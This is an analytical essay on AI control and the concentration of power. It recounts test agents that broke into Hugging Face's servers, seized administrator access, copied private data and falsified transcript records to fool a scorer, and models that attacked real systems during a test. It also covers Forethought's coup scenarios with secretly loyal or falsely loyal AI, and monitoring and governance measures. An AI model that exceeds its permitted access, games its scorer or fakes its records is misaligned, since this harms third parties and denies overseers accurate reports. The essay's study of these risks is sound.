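The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters and copied private data. Hugging Face had not agreed to this, so under the provisional definition it was a takeover of those machines, but a partial one because Hugging Face could still lock the agents out. The agents did not take over the company, whose staff kept making their own decisions. On July 19 the agents also became administrators of an OpenAI research cluster, which was another partial takeover.

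The 700 agents that broke into another company were rogue in Carlsmith's sense, but they came nowhere near the dominance his definition of loss of control requires. Under the European Code's wording, OpenAI had lost the ability to direct its models reliably but could still shut them down. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the episode is only a deviation, the same grade as a single unwanted purchase, unless it cost more than about $1.4 billion.

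Under Chin and colleagues' definition, OpenAI also lost control of the measurement. It ran the test to find out how well its models could exploit particular flaws, and it could not learn that from agents that were cheating or trying to cheat.

### When the model has the wrong picture

Anthropic's models have also attacked real systems during tests, for a different reason. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an outside partner had built the tests, and Anthropic wrote in its report that Claude "was told it was operating in a simulation without internet access". But somebody had connected it to the internet by mistake. One model published a malicious software package, another attacked outside systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

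If the models believed what they had been told, they were doing roughly what their testers had asked. It is as if the warehouse owner told the dispatcher that the floor was empty and ordered a collision test, forgetting that the night shift was still there. The owner would fully control the dispatcher's goal without controlling the result at all. Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. Teaching a model to respect limits might have helped at OpenAI, but it would do little for a model told that the limits don't matter because nothing is real.

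Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a remedy that could work in both situations. A program now monitors models for attempts to escape a test or unexpectedly reach the internet. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The task therefore stops before anyone has to decide whether the alert is serious.

An off switch is less useful against actions that take only a moment. Suppose a model under test sends the police a false tip about a murder. Nobody could unsend the tip, though this would not be a takeover, because the model gains control of nothing. If the police discarded the tip as spam, their own filter would have protected them, a form of the buffering in Ashby's law. Hugging Face also had to protect itself, although it had no control over the models and had not agreed to be part of a test. It detected and disclosed the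 break-in to its systems before OpenAI knew that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

In the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the developers or their partners set the original task. But the "GO" message suggests that an outsider who could post on such a board might steer a model without changing its weights or writing its instructions. OpenAI warns that others may deliberately use comparable models for attacks. A person who did so would control the goal from the start, and a model that followed orders perfectly would make the attack worse.

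### What OpenAI could have foreseen

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, 2026. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a separate suit in which a public interest nonprofit claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control.

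OpenAI's technical report instead calls the incident an outlier, caused by an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a company spokesman also told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. These two replies are in tension, because the more labs have identified a problem, the harder it is to call it unexpected.

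Whether the event was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted the agents' exact route through several previously unknown flaws. But by July 5 OpenAI's responders knew that agents in this same test had already broken into the shared software and made themselves administrators, so another attempt was easy to foresee. OpenAI can fairly answer that it closed the known gaps before restarting, and that the leaders of its response didn't understand what the message board meant. That answer excuses the leaders more than the company, since one of its teams had seen the behaviour in May.

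The dispute also bears on Wood's proposal that people can control a weapon by setting limits beforehand. A missile with a range of five miles can't look for ways to fly farther, but OpenAI's agents searched for days for ways around the limits the company had set. A controller who relies on limits for a system like that has to assume that some of them will fail in unforeseen ways, and so has to keep monitoring the system.

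### What incident reports cannot show

Companies choose most of what the public learns about such events. California's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents". Even a full count would mean little without a definition of an incident. One company might count every agent that ignored an instruction while another counted only those that got out of a test, which would make the more careful company look worse.

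OpenAI also set the terms of METR's investigation. It limited the investigators to seven questions and to a period that ended on July 13, six days before the agents took over OpenAI's own cluster. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it. The investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

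METR acknowledges that pressure and says it stands by its conclusions. It also says that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to look at more data. The findings about what the agents did are therefore probably sound. The reader's objection is stronger against any conclusion about how common such behaviour is or how well OpenAI handled it, which METR was not allowed to examine.

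The evidence also had weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries, because the agents had learned to make it look as though they had run a different command. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find.

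METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would help with incidents that companies notice but keep quiet about, though not with those that nobody notices. Suppose agents escape from 100 tests, and staff notice only the 30 escapes that cause an outage or set off an alarm. If staff contain all 30, the log will show a 100% containment rate because it omits the other 70 escapes.

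The Hugging Face agents crashed a shared service, set off alarms and filled a message board with tens of thousands of messages. When they planned to falsify their records, the reasoning METR saw was always about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI still took 12 days to find out what the agents were doing, and would presumably have taken longer if they had been hiding their activity.

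## Control of AI and the concentration of power

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous because they did things that OpenAI hadn't asked for. AI that did exactly what one person asked could be even more dangerous if that person wanted to seize a country. So far, anyone who wanted to do that has needed help from many other people, who could refuse.

### Why a few battalions can be enough

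*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) quotes a definition of a coup from the 1969 edition of Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État*. Plotters infiltrate "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" and use it to displace the government from control of the rest. According to an online summary of the handbook, Luttwak compares this to taking the controls of a fast-moving machine, because the plotters want the bureaucracy to keep working. Like the target intruder, who needed the dispatcher and its robots working, they need tax offices and police stations that will do the same work for a new government.

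Unlike the robots, officials and soldiers can object. Quinlivan explains that a coup succeeds when the rest of the state and the population quickly accept the new rulers. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and only half succeeded.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, compared 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants to find out why some coups fail. According to Good Authority's review of the book, *anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing. Officers join the side they expect to win, even if they prefer the other one.

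*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Danny Orbach, 2017) summarises Singh's account of the Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that large numbers of soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters themselves came to expect disobedience, called off their attack on the parliament, and soon lost.

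Orbach thinks Singh underrates the role of beliefs and civilians. In Tokyo in 1936, senior officers were divided over a rebellion until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered them to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a major television station, but the president reached the nation through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. On either account, plotters depend on other people's choices, and a soldier who refuses because he expects to lose obstructs them as much as one who refuses on principle.

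Rulers who have already won power face a similar problem, and Quinlivan gives figures for it. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, but keeping order by force can take 20, as in Northern Ireland during its conflict. The Alawites, the religious minority on which Syria's rulers relied, were 12% of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied 13.7 members per 1,000 Syrians. Saddam Hussein's tribe was about 0.1% of Iraq's population, or one person per 1,000, including children.

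Such rulers therefore have to arm people they trust less. They protect themselves with a second army to balance the first and several security agencies that watch the soldiers and one another. These precautions worked in Syria and Iraq, but Quinlivan found that they also kept both countries' armies from using their full strength.

### What obedient AI would change

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could free a ruler from this dependence. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can run robots that could replace soldiers. They describe three routes to power.

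Leaders could openly replace their staff with AI that is loyal to them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. The robots then obey some of the head of state's illegal orders.

Secret loyalties are a less visible way to gain power. The head of an AI company could order the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass this loyalty on to its successors, until some of them were designing or running an army's weapons. The army might test those weapons thoroughly, but only years after the loyalty began.

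The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Someone who had it could hack into an army's robots, or have automated factories build drones before anyone noticed. They could also use it for ordinary politics, asking how best to win elections and weaken the courts.

All of these routes rest on the argument that a president governs mostly by setting goals, which officials and soldiers turn into actions. What they are willing to do therefore limits the goals he can set. The economist Herbert Simon built this limit into his definition of authority in 1951. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) quotes him as saying that a worker lets the boss choose what the worker does, but generally only within an "area of acceptance". For example, a tax inspector will move to another office if her superiors ask, but may refuse to invent a tax debt for an opposition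 leader.

If an AI did her job and took its goals from the president alone, the area of acceptance would include everything the AI could do. The president could have any file altered or any street cleared by asking. He would still give short instructions, as the target intruder does, and leave nearly all the details to the AI, but he could also dictate the behaviour of any part of the state whenever he cared about it. His control through goals would then come close to total control of components.

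With robots, a ruler would also no longer be short of loyal helpers. At 20 per 1,000 residents, controlling a country of 20 million people takes a force of 400,000. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running 400,000 robots day and night for a year would cost about $63 billion at $18 an hour and $3.5 billion at $1. These figures don't show that robots can do the work, but if they can, the size of the force would depend on money and factories, and the ruler might not need to trust anyone else.

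Some of this power would not require illegal orders. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI, a president could have the past ten years of every opponent's taxes audited and leave his supporters' alone. Each audit might be lawful, so an AI trained only to obey the law could carry out all of them.

### Obedience, competence, deployment and rivals

The argument holds only if the AI obeys, and developers could train it not to. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse illegal orders and dividing command so that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. It also suggests the stricter rule that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

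Copies of one AI model would tend to refuse orders together or obey them together, which could make a plot more likely to succeed than if it relied on people. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, each with a 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, all 20 go along only about 12% of the time. If 20 copies of one model replace them, and the model has a 10% chance of refusing orders of this kind, the plot could succeed up to 90% of the time.

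The same uniformity could make an AI army safer than a human one. If a model reliably refused to join a coup, every copy would refuse, and a broadcast announcing that the plotters had already won would not necessarily change that. But a plotter with a copy of the model could privately test thousands of versions of an order and use the one that worked, which isn't possible with a human general. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems, which is a good reason to keep copies of those systems away from the people who command them.

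Secret loyalties are technically harder. Lamerton and Roger place them on a range from a fixed response to a fixed trigger, at the narrow end, to loyalty in almost any circumstances. The models they built are near the narrow end, but the company head in Forethought's scenario needs AI that serves him in situations he never described and passes its loyalty on intact to the next generation. If each handover worked 90% of the time, five in a row would work only 59% of the time. He could check and repair each generation, but he would need a reliable way to tell whether an AI was really loyal to him, which is the same problem auditors face.

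A coup may not require AI that stays obedient. Forethought points out that a leader might seize power with AI that only appeared loyal, then later lose that power to the AI. Everyone else would then face both dangers, a human takeover followed by a loss of control.

The AI must also be capable enough to seize power. Forethought said in April 2025 that its scenarios required abilities far beyond those of AI at the time. That gap has since narrowed, most obviously in hacking, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But taking command of thousands of military vehicles at once is much harder than breaking into a company's servers, and the vehicles must be able to operate without crews. A new ruler would also have to keep the country running, and if the power stations still needed human engineers, those engineers could strike.

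Deployment is the condition that governments can most directly control. Forethought argues that an army need not be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But if robots made up 5% of an army, the other 95% could still fight, and in Singh's account they would stay in barracks only if they expected the coup to succeed. Obedient robots might create that expectation, since the Soviet plotters' doubts about their own troops contributed to their failure. Even so, a coup with a small robot force would still be a coordination game involving the human soldiers, and it could fail. Full automation would remove this obstacle because there would be no human soldiers left to persuade.

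Armies have good reason to be cautious about deploying military AI. Forethought expects competition with other countries to make them less cautious, especially in a crisis, when a coup may seem a theoretical danger compared with losing a war. A group that secretly built up drones would not need an army to deploy anything, so this caution would not stop it. But the group would have to be so far ahead that nobody else could detect or match what it was making.

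If several developers have systems of similar ability, a government can buy from more than one and use each supplier's AI to check the others'. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall because training costs are rising, AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, and governments may merge projects for security. A single national project could better protect the technology from theft and reduce the pressure to race. But it would also leave the country with one supplier and no independent expert able to examine its work.

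Quinlivan describes how Saddam Hussein divided his forces so that none of them could remove him. Forethought proposes dividing control over AI for the opposite purpose, so that leaders still need other people's cooperation. Both kinds of division have drawbacks, and Forethought concedes that its safeguards could slow work down, which would give an ambitious leader an excuse to remove them. It still expects them to help, because many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. That seems plausible for an executive who ends up with sole access to a powerful model without planning to, but much less so for one who planned for it.

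### What counts as concentrated power

A coup is only one way for a few people to gain power over everyone else. Judging when they have too much requires a definition of power that covers wealth and elections as well as soldiers. Max Weber, a founder of sociology, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Like Shepherd's measure of control, this is a success rate, but only for cases in which somebody resists. A prime minister who passes every law she proposes may have little power in Weber's sense if she proposes only what parliament already wants.

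In their 2026 proposal *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber's definition of power, defining it as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when other people resist. They call a concentration of power extreme when AI has enabled one actor or a small group to acquire the power, the power severely disempowers a majority of people, and the result is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Gradual disempowerment could leave the majority just as powerless without putting a small group in charge.

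Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration in terms of the majority of the world's people. A coup in a country of 20 million could therefore succeed completely by Luttwak's definition without being extreme by theirs. A coup in the country that led the world in AI might be extreme, and Forethought argues that the coup's leaders could go on to control other countries.

The definition also requires the group to use its power against people, so it excludes someone who could dictate to everyone but had not yet done so. This omission is riskier here than in a definition of takeover, because the purpose is to prevent the harm. The condition about entrenchment has a similar drawback, since anyone who could confirm that a regime was irreversible would be too late to prevent it. More helpfully, Stead and Hobbs identify changes that observers could watch for earlier. Heads of state have always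 needed a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and company heads have needed boards and executives. A leader who no longer needs such people is free of an important restraint, whether or not he has yet done anything wrong.

People who say that AI is concentrated often mean different things. They may mean that few companies can develop the best models, that few own the computers that run them, or that few people decide what the models do. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. These figures describe who supplies AI, but customers may still choose most of the tasks it performs.

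Some writers argue that if millions of people direct AI systems towards different ends, the systems are less likely to act together for one person or for themselves, even if only three companies built them. The argument is sound as long as the users' control is real. If 500 warehouse owners buy their AI dispatchers from one supplier and each sets his own delivery target, control looks widely dispersed. But if the supplier can send out an update that changes every target overnight, he can control all 500 warehouses, and the owners are still in control only because he hasn't sent one.

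A secret loyalty would give the supplier the same power and be harder for the owners to notice. The concentration of control therefore depends on who could override the users and whether the users could find out and switch to another supplier in time, which we can't learn by counting users or companies.

### Who rules when an AI interprets the orders

Even a leader with no rivals would have to rely on his AI to interpret what he wanted. Aghion and Tirole offer a way to analyse this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have the right to choose a company's directors but often have little control over them. Similarly, a president has real authority over only a few of the decisions that the executive branch makes.

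In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority depends on who is informed. A superior and a subordinate can each find out about several possible projects. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the one he likes best, and she approves it because she could do much worse by picking blindly. He then has real authority, even though she could overrule him at any time.

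Leaving out the cost of finding things out, the superior can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Here B is what her favourite project is worth to her, E is the probability that she is informed, and e is the probability that the subordinate is informed. The term α is the share of B she can expect when he gets his favourite project, so it measures how well their interests agree.

Suppose a leader understands 5% of the decisions before him and his AI understands all of them. If α is 0.8, he gets 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8, or 81% of what he would get if he understood everything. If α is 0.2, he gets 24%. In both cases he approves the AI's proposal 95% of the time, so someone watching him sign papers would see no difference, and the leader might not either.

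Replacing officials with AI would make E smaller. Aghion and Tirole show that an overloaded superior loses effective control and approves many projects that are bad for her. If a leader can study 20 decisions a day and his government makes 1,000 that matter to him, he can check 2% of them. If a much faster AI government makes 100,000, he can check 0.02%. Removing people who could refuse him would also remove people who could explain what the government was doing, and nearly everything would then depend on α.

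The leader's real situation might be worse than the one in the model. In the model, his chance of being informed depends on his own effort, but an AI that wrote all his briefings could decide what he learned. He might also misjudge α if the AI behaved well whenever he was likely to check.

An AI can make most of the decisions without being the one in control. If its goals are the leader's, he loses nothing by giving it real authority. One useful test is what would happen if he changed his mind. Suppose that for ten years he has wanted the capital's old quarter preserved, and the AI has preserved it. If he now wants it demolished and the AI has it demolished, he was in control all along. If the AI instead keeps finding good reasons to delay, he may have seemed to be in control only because he wanted the same thing as the AI.

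The people who wrote the AI's rules could have real authority too. Rules always leave some cases unclear, and Forethought considers three ways for an AI to handle them. It could infer what the rules' writers intended, but they might have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text. It could predict how a committee would rule, but a committee that every AI system obeyed could stage a coup, whereas a supreme court that claimed all the powers of government today would fail because the army would ignore it. Or the AI could rely on its own judgement, but then it might exploit loopholes that no one had foreseen. Forethought finds none of these fully satisfactory and recommends testing systems on as many strange cases as possible beforehand. Each method gives somebody the power to interpret the rules, so a country's choice of method would be a constitutional decision as well as a technical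 one.

### Votes and appointments at Anthropic

Companies that build AI already separate formal from real authority. The clearest recent example is Anthropic, which became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains how the company's five classes of shares divide the votes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
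|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% of the total, however many shares exist |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on almost everything, including the directors that the trust doesn't choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

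The two single shares give their holders no claim on profits, so wealth and control are almost completely separate. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company, which would not weaken the Class F share. Four of the seven founders are enough to decide how to vote that share. If no majority of them agrees, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's, so the public decides. The Class F share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

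The trust formally controls the board because it elects four of the seven directors, while the founders elect three. However, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a check on one of the trust's four seats. If the trust names a director to that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a staff vote. The trust can therefore count on filling only three seats without anyone else's agreement, one short of a majority. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which reprints a Reuters report, one member of the nominating committee is Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president.

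Vacancies also affect who controls the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), points out that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the rules in force before the share sale, the chief executive broke ties. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust was not public when loops wrote. An outsider could therefore use the share register to find out who could vote, but would need other sources to learn who could change the voters.

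All these rights concern appointments and shareholder votes, which only indirectly affect the decisions that matter most for safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asked who at Anthropic would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, had not seen any explicit requirement that the board make that decision. OpenAI has a committee with the explicit power to halt a release, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough. In practice, the committee's authority depends on how much it finds out before the release.

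A board can have formal authority over an AI company without controlling it in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The revolt worked because the company could not run without its staff. If AI did most of their work, the outcome of such a dispute might depend on whose instructions the AI accepted when the board and the chief executive gave opposite orders.

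Voting rights also give no protection against someone who tampers with the models. An executive who could alter a model's training unnoticed might give it a loyalty that no director or shareholder had approved. Forethought recommends having several people review the training code, giving different teams control of different stages, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the weights, but not a loyalty added before the fingerprint was made, so the company would still depend on people who could notice the tampering and were willing to report it.
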